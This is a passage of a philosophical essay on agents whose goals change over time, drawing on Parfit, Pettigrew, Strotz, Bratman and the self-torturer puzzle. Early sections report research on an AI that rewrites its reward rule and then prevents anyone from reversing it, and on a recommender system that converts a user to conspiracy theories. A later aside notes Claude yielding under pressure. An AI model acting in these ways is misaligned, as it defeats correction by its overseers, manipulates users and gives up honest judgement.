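*V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + *V*₀(*s*₃) + …

while one that follows the contributor's principle maximizes

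*V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + *V*₃(*s*₃) + …

An agent can raise the second sum by improving the world or by acquiring a rule that is easier to satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study this problem mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 each round. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its scoring rule with one that always returns 1. If it would average 0.5 a round by playing well, then over 100 rounds it would score 50 by the chess rule and about 100 by the new one. An agent that judges the future by its future rule will therefore make the switch, after which it will stop caring about chess and need only prevent anyone from switching it back.

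Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of the modification and judges the future by its current goal. They deliberately exaggerate that ability by letting the agent make any change at any time. But a cup agent with even a little control over its January goal would have no reason to settle for paperclips, because by the contributor's standard its most intelligent choice would be to become satisfied with everything.

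The same problem can arise when one agent influences another's goals. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, the total reaches +100 after three exposures and keeps rising. By that measure, the system should convert him, although he initially wants never to see such material.

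Using only a person's initial preferences has drawbacks too. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The researchers compared eight standards for dealing with changing preferences and found a flaw in each. Some reward undesirable influence, while others are so restrictive that they permit only inaction in many situations.

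They also point out that our verdict may change if the same scores describe a different case. Suppose the system introduces Bob to opera, which he hates at first and then loves. Many people would now approve of the influence, although every score is the same. So we can't use these scores alone to decide which of Bob's preferences to trust, and we also have to know what the change is.

Sometimes an agent's choice determines which goal it will have, and the contributor's principle may then favor an odd choice or none. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values self-direction too much to enjoy police work now, but she knows that the job would probably make her value conformity more. Police work would then suit her later values very slightly better than conservation suits her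 present ones. If we score the two fits at 71 and 70 out of 100, she should take the police job under the principle, even though she would now find it frustrating.

Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is deciding whether to write a novel. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and the book would fall short of the higher standards. She will regret writing it if she does, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. The argument from regret would rule out both options. Since she has to choose one, doing so can't be a fault in her reasoning.

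### Keeping options open

The contributor also argues that since no agent can be certain its final goal won't change, it should prefer actions that will be useful whatever it comes to want. He illustrates this with a parable in which a Christian, a Muslim, a humanist, an existentialist and a nihilist fail to help a crowd decide which of five alternatives is best. A simple man then proposes the one that leaves the most freedom to change the decision later.

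His everyday examples are a passenger who accepts free checked baggage without expecting to need it, and a traveller who finds a mysterious object and carries it for a while to learn whether it is useful. Both choices are sound. Suppose the object has a 20 per cent chance of being worth 10 units to the traveller, and carrying it is a burden of 1 unit. Picking it up then has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = +1 unit.

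The 10 units here measure how well the object would serve goals the traveller already has, such as staying warm and fed. He is uncertain only about the means. Suppose instead that he has a 20 per cent chance of acquiring a new final goal, and that the object would be worth 10 by that goal and nothing by his present ones. Picking it up is then worth −1 by his present goals, and +1 only if he counts the satisfaction of a goal he doesn't have. This difference between the two cases is a reason to confine the argument to instrumental goals, though the contributor says there is none.

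Decision theory gives some support to keeping options open. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asks what rational agents would tend to do if we selected their desires at random. He finds some bias towards choices that allow more choices later, and a bias towards preserving one's desires. An agent needs options to satisfy its current desires, and it is more likely to use them that way if it keeps those desires.

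The argument could extend to final goals if the agent were unsure what it currently wants. Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. A school-leaver who can't tell whether she cares more about medicine or music has good reason to keep both possible. She is uncertain about a present fact, what she values, so the ordinary argument covers her case.

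The argument could also extend to final goals if some goals are worth having whatever one wants, and an agent could discover them. The contributor seems to believe this, as he says that people can discover values and that an intelligent agent would sort things into valuable, not valuable and unknown. An agent that wanted to do whatever is truly worthwhile should avoid closing off possibilities while it looks. But this version of the argument needs objective values and an agent that cares about them, which is close to what Häggström called a tall order. It also covers only changes in which the agent learns something, so it doesn't apply to the cup agent, which discovers nothing about the worth of paperclips at New Year.

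Finally, an agent might want its later goals to be satisfied, whatever they turn out to be. A commenter gave the example of someone who hates chocolate but knows that his taste will switch tomorrow. He has reason to collect chocolate today, because he wants to enjoy what he eats and will go on wanting that. A paperclip maximizer about to become a stamp maximizer has no lasting goal of this kind. The commenter expected it to make as many paperclips as possible before its goal changes at midnight, and then perhaps destroy itself so that the stamp maximizer couldn't turn them into stamps.

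The contributor tried to avoid relying on any such wish by starting from an agent with no goals. He argued that it would still prepare for goals it might acquire, and would therefore seek power. When he put this to Claude, it asked why an agent without goals would care about its future preferences. He answered that this "goal like structure" arises from uncertainty about the future. But an agent that is unsure what it will want has no reason to prepare unless it already cares whether it will get it. Claude eventually conceded, but this is weak evidence because language models often give in when someone pushes hard enough. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is more careful on this point. Its author grants that pure reason can't compel a mind that starts with no assumptions, and instead bases the case for keeping options open on which agents survive.

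An agent that expects its goals to get worse, judged by its present goals, may do better to limit its future options. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who is due to inherit large estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. Judged by the goals he has when he makes it, his plan is more intelligent because it makes it harder for him to change his mind.

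### Reasons that hold at all times

The contributor might find better support in Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Nagel opposes the view that a person's reasons depend only on what she desires at the time. On that view, she might have no reason today to prepare for something she knows she will have reason to do tomorrow. She might also have reason to prepare for something she knows she will have no reason to do. As an example of the second case, Nagel imagines a man who suddenly wants to become a policeman when he turns thirty-five, although he doesn't expect to still want this by then or to have any other reason to do it.

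Nagel holds that reasons are timeless, so if there will be a reason for something to happen on a certain date, there is already a reason to help bring it about. Someone who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to study it now, even if she has no desire to. Nagel thinks prudent people see this because they regard the present as no more real than any other time in their lives.

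On Nagel's view, if wanting paperclips will give the cup agent a reason to make them in January, it has a reason to prepare in December, and this might outweigh the loss of 10 cups. But we would still have to show that the January goal provides a reason. Nagel considers a man who values spontaneity, risk and strong emotion, and who expects that in twenty years he will value security, wealth and status. Nagel allows that if the man is convinced those later values are worthless, he may deny that they give him any reason to act. He can accept that reasons are timeless and still hold that his present ideals provide them. The cup agent could take the same attitude to paperclips.

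If reasons are timeless, past goals should count as well as future ones. Parfit discusses a person who for years wanted above all to be a poet and no longer does. Few people think he ought to write poems now for the sake of his former ambition. But if the cup agent should prepare for paperclips in December because it *will* want them, then perhaps it should go on making some cups in January because it *did* want them. The contributor counts future goals but not past ones, and he doesn't explain why.

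Parfit contrasts the self-interest theory with the present-aim theory. Under the first, a person should do whatever would make her life go best as a whole, so next year's interests count as much as today's. Under the second, she should do whatever would best achieve her current aims. Parfit argues that the self-interest theory is in an awkward position between the present-aim theory and morality, because it allows her to disregard other people's aims but not her own future ones. A defender of the present-aim theory can ask why she must give weight to aims she doesn't have yet if she may disregard aims that belong to other people.

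The self-interest theory also assumes that the agent has interests. A person who prepares for her old age is looking after someone who can be comfortable or miserable. Southan notes that a machine might have no well-being, in which case giving up a goal can't make it worse off. If the cup agent has none, it has no prudential reason to prepare for January.

Parfit's best-known example of a foolish attitude to the future is a man with Future-Tuesday Indifference, who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but beforehand he would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is an arbitrary label. Parfit thinks his preference is irrational even though it rests on no false belief. Bostrom counted the man as possibly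 irrational but still intelligent.

Like the cup agent, Parfit's man knows that his ranking will change at midnight. On Monday he books an agonizing operation for Tuesday to avoid a mild one on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. In her reply to Parfit, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street argues that what people have reason to do depends ultimately on their own values, so a sufficiently coherent eccentric need not be making a mistake. According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she says that the earlier and later stages of such a person would effectively be at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday stage suffer.

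We could change Parfit's example so that the man is also indifferent to Tuesday's pain while it is happening. He would then never regret his Monday bookings. He would be very strange, but his plans would succeed by every ranking of outcomes he ever had. If he seems less irrational than Parfit's original, then the original troubled us partly because his preferences on Monday and Tuesday conflict, and not only because they are odd. Parfit's man can't end that conflict by predicting better, because he already foresees everything that will happen, including his regret.

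### Weighing several selves

For more than a decade Pettigrew struggled to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued his time with friends and expected parenthood to leave less of it, but he had seen some of them come to value time with a new child even more. He asks whether such choices should be based on the values he has when he chooses, the ones he will have when the consequences arrive, his past ones, or some mixture.

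Two of his examples seem to call for opposite answers. Erik can pay his pension scheme an extra £50 now for a trip, when he is ninety, to a theme park full of frightening rides. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. Fernando can make an irreversible choice to have his scheme give a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities after he retires. He approves of this now but knows he will later prefer to leave the money to his children. Most people would tell Erik to follow his later values and keep the £50, but many would think Fernando entitled to follow his present ones.

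Parfit's distinction between desires that are conditional on their own persistence and desires that aren't helps to explain this. I may want to swim tonight, but only if I still feel like it then. Erik's desire for the rides is of this kind, since there is no point in a thrill he won't enjoy. Fernando's isn't, because the charities could use the money just as well after he had stopped caring about them. We don't know which kind of desire the agent in the puzzle about cups has. It loses nothing when its goal changes if it wants cups next year only if it still wants them then, but if it wants them regardless, it has Bostrom's reason to resist.

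Pettigrew's own solution is to let all the selves have a say. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves I*, a later blog post, describes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values. A person should give each self's values a weight and choose the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose that the cup agent gives its later goal a weight *w* and its present goal the rest, 1 − *w*. Starting the factory costs 10 cups, each worth 1 unit by the present goal. If each of the 1,000 extra paperclips is worth 0.05 units by the later goal, they are worth 50 in total, and the agent should start now if

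50*w* > 10(1 − *w*),

which means a weight above one sixth. If each paperclip is worth only 0.001 units, the later goal has to receive more than ten elevenths of the weight. So the agent also needs an exchange rate between what a cup is worth by one goal and what a paperclip is worth by another, and it is hard to say what would make such a rate correct. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can compare values between selves at all, and the second half of his book to setting the weights.

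The comparison is easier for the student, because both of her rankings measure the loan in the same units. It was worth +1.9 by her first ranking and −2.9 by her later one. If she had known this change was coming, signing would have been right under Pettigrew's method only if she gave her later ranking less than about 40 per cent of the weight. With better forecasting she would be surer of the change, and with better mathematics she would find the threshold faster, but she could not use either skill to determine how much weight her later ranking deserves.

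## When choices that look best one at a time end in regret

The student's two rankings belonged to different periods of her life, but many people regret a choice because it conflicts with a ranking they held before choosing and hold again soon afterwards. We can fault them by their own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who wants to save for a decent retirement. Whenever a contribution is due, she prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence and cut back afterwards. Each postponement makes little difference to her savings, but together they can leave her without the retirement she wanted.

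### Preference reversal

Experiments by the psychologist George Ainslie and others suggest that people and other animals discount a reward steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently after that. A simple formula with this shape is

value = amount / (1 + delay).

Suppose a woman can have either 50 units on day 10 or 100 units on day 13, and the delay is in days.

| Today | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 | She prefers |
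|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 | To wait for the 100 |
| Day 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 | To wait for the 100 |
| Day 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 | Neither |
| Day 9 | 25 | 20 | To take the 50 |
| Day 10 | 50 | 25 | To take the 50 |

Her preference reverses, even though she learns nothing new on day 8, because under this formula the first day of delay halves a reward's value, while the eleventh reduces it by only about 8 per cent. On day 0 both rewards are far away, so three extra days matter little. On day 10 the same three days cut the value of the 100 to a quarter. The borrower who weighted everything in the future at 0.6 changed his mind about the loan for a similar reason, since his whole discount applied at the first moment of delay.

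A constant discount factor never has this effect. If the smaller reward is *n* days away and the daily factor is *d*, the two rewards are worth 50*d*ⁿ and 100*d*ⁿ⁺³. The larger is therefore worth 2*d*³ times as much as the smaller, whatever *n* is. With a factor of 0.8, the 100 is worth 1.02 times as much as the 50, so the agent always prefers to wait. With 0.75, it is worth 0.84 times as much, so the agent always prefers the 50. The second agent is impatient, but it never abandons a plan.

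Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if people discount by delay and keep reconsidering their plans, only a constant discount rate guarantees that they will keep confirming their original plan. For example, they must give 1957 and 1958 the same relative weight in 1957 as they did in 1956. Strotz also allows people to favour particular dates. Valuing champagne more on one's birthday causes no reversal, because the birthday doesn't become more special as it gets closer.

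Once day 13 has passed, delay no longer favours either reward. If the woman then compares only the amounts, she will wish she had waited. Until day 8 she prefers to wait, as she does again at the end, and she prefers the 50 for only a few days in between.

People who judge by means-end skill can't simply call her choice on day 10 a mistake, because it was best by the ranking she had that day. They can criticise her for doing nothing on day 0, when she wanted the 100 and could have predicted that she would take the 50. Strotz likewise sees nothing obviously irrational in a person who is in conflict with himself over time, but he says rational behaviour requires that person to take the conflict into account.

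### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) presents a case in which the agent's preferences never change. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the device has settings from 0 to 1000, and neighbouring settings feel the same to him. Once a week he may compare all the settings, and then he must decide whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down.

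At every setting he prefers one more step, because he gets the money and feels no difference. At 1000 he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain, and he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, yet he also prefers 0 to 1000. Philosophers call preferences that loop like this intransitive.

Such preferences can lose a person money. Suppose Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time he can switch to one he prefers. He starts with C and $100, switches to B, then to A, then back to C, and ends with C and $97. But the self-torturer's preferences look ordinary. Quinn compares the self-torturer to people who like eating and care about their appearance, since one more bite never makes them look fatter but many bites do.

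Perhaps the man is making an arithmetic mistake by counting a very small increase in pain as none. Suppose each payment is worth 1 unit to him, and the pain at setting *s* does him *s*²/500 units of harm in total. The first step adds only 0.002 units of harm. The step from 250 to 251 adds 1.002, slightly more than its payment is worth. He should therefore stop at 250, where he is 125 units ahead. If he rounds the harm from every step down to zero, he goes on to 1000 and ends up 1,000 units behind.

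Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy defended a diagnosis of this kind, which Tenenbaum and Raffman recount in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain at each. He describes the lowest and highest settings differently, so some neighbouring settings must differ in how often he uses each description. He might call one "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent. That is evidence of a difference he can't feel in a single comparison. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) similarly holds that our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree.

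Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the man may care only about how he feels at the moment, whatever he would say on other occasions. Their stronger objection is that if the step from 250 to 251 isn't worth its payment, the man should refuse it even when no other offers will follow. Yet they think someone with mild back pain may sensibly accept $100,000, the payment in their version, for one injection that makes the pain imperceptibly worse. Arntzenius and McCarthy could reply that another payment means less to a man who already has hundreds of them, but the experimenters could raise the payments as he gets richer.

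Some versions of the puzzle involve risk instead of pain. Suppose every cigarette carries an independent chance of one in 100,000 of causing cancer. Smoking twenty a day for forty years would carry a risk of about 95 per cent, while smoking ten in a lifetime would carry a risk of about one in ten thousand. If every cigarette gives the same pleasure, each choice to smoke is exactly like the last. Standard theory then seems to require a person with stable preferences to smoke either every time or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is obviously reasonable to smoke a few and stop.

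### Judging the series

Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that we have to judge a series of choices as a whole, as well as each choice in it. Their main example is writing a book. No single hour of work is necessary, because the author could skip any one hour to read the newspaper and still finish. But if she reads the paper whenever an hour of writing would make no difference, she will never write the book. They call a project like this vague, because there is no definite moment when it is complete and no definite set of hours that it takes.

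On their account, a vague project requires the author to do enough work overall, and permits her to work at a particular moment even if she would prefer to do something else. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is. The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and living relatively free of pain. He has to stop at a setting that is acceptable for both, but no particular setting is the right one.

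They support this with the example of a man who forgets each step as soon as he takes it, believes that his pain comes from an accident, and expects no further offers. Like the ordinary self-torturer, he ends up in agony, but he seems to have acted reasonably on what he knew. The ordinary self-torturer made the same choices and seems foolish, so the difference must lie in what the self-torturer knew about the series.

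In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. Elson compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap, in which taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet eventually no heap remains. Everyone faces that paradox, so if vague projects are only instances of it, they give us no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

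Chrisoula Andreou notes that the man can sort the settings into groups, such as acceptable and terrible, as well as preferring some to others. Andreou holds that he cannot rationally choose from a lower group when a higher one is available, even if his preferences over single steps form a loop. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, also leaves those preferences as they are. He grants that every advance satisfies them better than staying put, but argues that in some instances the man ought not to advance.

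Each of these diagnoses faults the man by his own wants. If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, he has overlooked a harm. If Tenenbaum and Raffman or Andreou are right, he has compared each setting only with the next and never considered where the whole series of choices would leave him. This second fault is new to people who judge intelligence by means-end skill, because a person can commit it while choosing the better option every time. They should still accept it as a fault, because Tenenbaum and Raffman rely only on the principle that people should take the necessary means to their ends, and stopping at some setting is a necessary means to a life without agony.

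### Planning round oneself, binding oneself and keeping a plan

Strotz uses the word "spendthrift" for people who don't notice that their plans will change. People who do notice can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Philosophers call this sophisticated choice.

Suppose that on day 0 the woman with the two rewards can give up both in exchange for 20 units on day 3. On day 0 she values this offer at 20/4 = 5. If she wrongly expects to wait for the 100, she will decline and end up taking the 50, which she values at only 4.5 on day 0. If she correctly predicts that she would take the 50, she will accept the 20. Foresight then gets her the best result she can reach by her day 0 ranking, but it leaves her with the smallest of the three sums, and by day 14 she may regret that as well.

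She does better if she can bind herself, which Strotz calls precommitment. His paper opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses asks his companions to tie him up, and to add more ropes if he begs for release. On day 0 the woman values the 100 at about 2.6 more than the 50, so she would gain by paying anything less than that immediately for a contract that makes the 50 unavailable. A penalty could be cheaper. If she has to pay a friend 30 for taking the 50, then on day 10 taking it is worth only 20 to her, while waiting is worth 25. She therefore waits and never pays the penalty.

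Binding also has risks, because a person who has bound herself can't respond to news. If the woman's roof collapses on day 9, she may need the 50 for good reasons she couldn't have foreseen.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out without any such device. A resolute woman gets the 100 and pays nobody. Quinn similarly advised the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and stick to it.

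Strotz had already rejected this idea. He thought it irrational to follow a plan that is no longer best merely because it once was. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Andreou, explains how the advice conflicts with the standard account of means and ends, under which an agent must not give up something he would prefer, all things considered. When the man reaches his planned stopping point, he prefers the next setting and can have it. On the standard account, he is therefore wrong to stop there, or at any other setting below 1000.

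Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) object that strong resolution leaves too little room for a person's agency when she acts, as if she were a machine locked into its plan. The notes also find sophisticated choice unsatisfactory, because the person still gives in to temptation. White (2017) considers both plan-based solutions to Quinn's puzzle and Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution incomplete.

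### Bratman's no-regret condition

Michael Bratman looks for a position between these policies. According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman objects that resolution prevents people from responding when their ranking of the options changes, and that sophistication can't explain why people should sometimes keep an intention despite their current ranking.

*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) describes a person who enjoys wine with dinner but also wants to work afterwards. Before dinner she prefers one glass to two, because a second would spoil her evening's work. During dinner she briefly prefers to have a second glass just this once, though she still thinks a general habit of one glass is better than a habit of two.

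Bratman argues that plans are useful because people have limited time for thinking and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. They therefore have reason not to reopen every decision, which creates a presumption in favour of an existing plan. But a clear present preference for something else normally defeats that presumption, because otherwise people would be following their policies for their own sake.

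Anticipated regret can stop the present preference from winning. As the MIT notes set out the condition, it has two parts.

- If you keep to the plan, you will be glad of it when the plan is over.
- If you abandon the plan, you will regret it when the plan is over.

The diner knows that both are true of her, so she can rationally refuse the second glass even while she wants it more. Bratman gives later regret this role because he thinks planners normally identify with how they will see things afterwards. Edward Hinchman's *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) calls this a "twice-future" perspective because it belongs to someone who looks back on both forming the intention and acting on it.

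Like the contributor who thought the cup agent should prepare for paperclips, Bratman gives weight to a later point of view. His case is much better, because the diner's later view agrees with the one she held before dinner, whereas the cup agent had never wanted paperclips. He also argues, without appealing to regret, that the diner's general policy has a stronger claim to represent her own point of view than her preference for one more glass. The policy helps to organise her life over months and years, while the preference concerns only the next few minutes.

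### The toxin puzzle

Bratman and the defenders of resolution disagree about Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Mele (1992) quotes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and you may change your mind once you have the money.

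Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, you will already have the money or have failed to earn it, and drinking can't change that, so you will have good reason not to drink. If you know this at midnight, you can hardly intend to drink, so it seems you can't earn the million.

A resolute person can say that intending to drink the toxin is part of the best plan available, and that she carries out her plans, so she drinks it and is rich. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, denies that drinking would be rational, because the case fails his condition about regret. If she drank, she would be ill for nothing by the end of the plan, and if she kept the money and poured the toxin away, she would have nothing to regret.

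| Policy | Second glass of wine | Toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | Expects to give in, and plans for it | Can't intend to drink, so gets no money |
| Resolute choice | Refuses | Drinks and gets the million |
| No-regret condition | Refuses | Can't intend to drink, so gets no money |

Bratman's condition gives the more natural answer about what to do in the afternoon, since nobody gains anything by drinking. But people who follow it predictably do worse than resolute people when someone pays for intentions. A defender of means-end skill can accept this without calling them unintelligent, because the billionaire is paying for a state of mind that is hard to have while thinking clearly, as he would be if he paid people to believe that the moon is made of cheese.

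Quinn's puzzle is harder for Bratman to handle. Suppose the self-torturer planned to stop at 25 but, on getting there, wants to go on to 26. Bratman thinks the self-torturer should expect to regret going on, because if he breaks this decision he has little reason to think he would keep to any other, and so he would end up at 1000. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational man has good reason to think he will stop before the last setting, because it is plainly unacceptable. If he stops at 26, he has an extra payment and pain that feels no different from the pain at 25. He then has nothing to regret, so Bratman's condition gives him no reason to have stopped at 25.

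This is a serious objection to the condition as a rule for all rational agents, but a weaker objection to its use by people who know themselves. Someone who has broken every previous diet with "just this one" has excellent evidence that one exception will lead to another, and he would be foolish to ignore it. His prediction of regret is an ordinary forecast from experience. Someone who has often made a single exception and then stopped has much less reason to keep rigidly to a plan.

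### Regretting that a pleasure is over

Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan (2015) use a principle about regret to criticise future bias, the preference for pleasures to be still to come and pains to be over. Nearly everyone has this preference. In a version of an example by Parfit, you wake in hospital unsure whether you had a ten-hour painful operation yesterday or will have a nine-hour one tomorrow. Most people would hope they had the ten-hour operation yesterday, although that means more pain in their lives as a whole.

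In *Future Bias and Regret*, Bnefsi sets out Greene and Sullivan's argument. Under their principle, Weak No Regrets, people who have full and accurate information about the effects of their options may rationally avoid options they know they will regret in favour of options they know they will never regret. The principle permits this but doesn't require it. By "regret", Greene and Sullivan mean only a preference for having done otherwise.

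In one of their examples, Jack wins a free dinner that he can have on any night of the coming week. All the nights are equally good, and he chooses Monday. On Tuesday he regrets his choice because he wishes the dinner were still ahead of him. To avoid this regret, he would have to book the last night available. In another, Billy can have two cookies now or one later. If he eats the two, he will soon wish he had chosen the one, because it would still be ahead of him.

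Greene and Sullivan argue from these cases in four steps.

1. It is permissible to avoid certain regret.
2. People who have future bias and avoid certain regret will put off good things for no good reason, or exchange better things for worse ones.
3. It is irrational to do this.
4. So future bias is irrational.

Bnefsi rejects step 2. Jack's regret is temporary, because after the last possible night every dinner he could have chosen is in the past, and he no longer has any reason to prefer one to another. Bnefsi holds that permanent regret can justify avoiding an option, but that temporary regret doesn't justify it in the same way. Someone who tries a strange dish in a restaurant may regret it for a few minutes before coming to like it, and people who avoided all such regrets would miss a great deal.

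Weak No Regrets doesn't apply to Billy, because he will regret every option at some point. If he chooses the one cookie and eats it, he will wish he had waited longer. Bnefsi proposes that in such cases people should choose the least regrettable option, which for Billy is the two cookies.

The reply about Billy works only if he can put off the single cookie for as long as he likes. Suppose he could have it only on Friday. Once he had eaten it, he couldn't wish he had waited longer. But by Saturday both options would be in the past, and if he cares at all about past pleasures, he would prefer to have had two. He would regret the single cookie from then on, whereas his regret over eating two would have ended on Friday. So Bnefsi's distinction between temporary and permanent regret still favours the two cookies.

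The reply about Jack is less convincing, because he loses nothing by waiting. If all the nights are equally good, he may choose the last one to avoid even temporary regret, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational. Step 3 is the weak point in his case.

Bnefsi also doubts that "regret" is the right word. People who regret something normally think things would have gone better if they had acted differently, but Jack's dinner would have been no better on Sunday. Bnefsi suggests saying instead that Jack changes his mind. If so, certain regret in Greene and Sullivan's sense can follow a choice that made the dinner itself no worse in any way, and the fact that Jack could foresee the regret is not evidence about his intelligence.

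### Reasoning or will

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), Shefrin and Thaler complain that economists had discussed inconsistency and precommitment without dealing directly with self-control, which they call the essence of the problem. If they are right, many foreseeable regrets have little to do with intelligence. Whether an agent that regrets its choices can count as intelligent depends on where it goes wrong.

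Suppose the woman has taken the smaller reward twenty times before, but on day 0 still expects to wait. Her belief about her own behaviour is false, and she has good evidence against it. Suppose instead that she correctly predicts she will give in, but ignores a free contract that would prevent it. She then fails to take an easy means to something she wants. People who judge intelligence by means-end skill should count both as failures of intelligence.

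But she may predict correctly, find no way to commit herself to waiting, and take the 50 on day 10. She does nothing wrong by the ranking she has that day. She might also take the 50 while judging, even on day 10, that the 100 is better. In that case her reasoning is sound but her will is weak. She can state the sizes of both rewards correctly, although Plato's Socrates would insist that she has misjudged them. Since more calculation wouldn't help her, she would do better with something that keeps her from taking the 50, such as a locked box.

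We could tell these cases apart by offering her the contract on day 0, with her past record in front of her. If she signs, she understands her situation and only lacks the power to resist when the time comes, like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. If she refuses, her reasoning is at fault if she is sure that this time will be different, but it may be sound if she wants to keep the 50 available for emergencies.

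The self-torturer isn't weak-willed, since he never acts against his judgement of the choice in front of him. He goes wrong by treating a thousand connected choices as if each were the only one. More resolve would help him only after he recognised that he needed to stop somewhere, and recognising that takes reasoning.

Those who define intelligence as means-end skill therefore have to accept a limited version of the argument from regret. An agent reasons badly if it could have foreseen that it would regret a series of choices, judged by preferences it held while it could still act, and if preventing this was worth what it would have required, judged by those same preferences. Defenders of this view can still deny that everyone who ends in regret was unintelligent, or that the agent should have cared more about the future. But they have to judge plans and policies as well as single acts, because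 an agent that picks the best next step every time can still fail to get what it wants.

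## Whether a short horizon or a narrow task lowers intelligence

If picking the best next step every time can end in regret, we might require an intelligent agent to always keep its regret small. Machine learning researchers make this requirement precise by defining regret as the best reward the agent could have obtained, judged in hindsight, minus the reward it did obtain.

### The two doors

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can never come back. Behind one door it will get a reward of 1 each round, and behind the other it will get nothing, but it doesn't know which is which. Whichever door it chooses, its regret after 100 rounds will be 100, the largest possible, if the reward is behind the other door. Tossing a coin lowers the expected regret to 50 wherever the reward is, and no other method can guarantee a lower expected regret.

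If the agent could come back, its ignorance would matter little. At worst, it would try the wrong door, earn nothing in the first round, and then switch, for a regret of 1.

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), Arora, Dekel and Tewari in effect prove a general version of this result. For any method of choosing, they construct an opponent that punishes one first move for ever, whatever the player does later. If the player has a one-half chance of opening with that move, its expected regret is about half the number of rounds. Learning theorists usually hope for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but no method can achieve this against the opponent constructed for it.

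Better reasoning wouldn't help the agent choose a door, because it has nothing to reason from. If intelligence required low regret in every possible world, nothing could be intelligent. We can still expect an intelligent agent to look for clues. Like the woman who could pay to learn whether her bet would win, it should be willing to pay up to 50 units for information about the doors.

### Trying everything

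Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement that doesn't count past mistakes against an agent. An agent meets it if it eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it has reached. An agent behind the wrong door meets it immediately, because nothing it could do there would earn more reward.

Even this requirement is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that meet it in every environment a computer program could describe. Suppose such an agent has pressed a button five times and got nothing. One possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives the highest reward for ever after the sixth press. An agent that never pressed again would fail in that environment. The same argument applies after each further press that brings nothing, so the agent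 has to keep trying the button for ever.

It also has to keep trying every other course of action, including those that might destroy it. If each dangerous attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. Cohen and his co-authors prove that the agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose any real opportunity to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction. Their proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment earns nearly the highest reward for ever.

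One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a lot.

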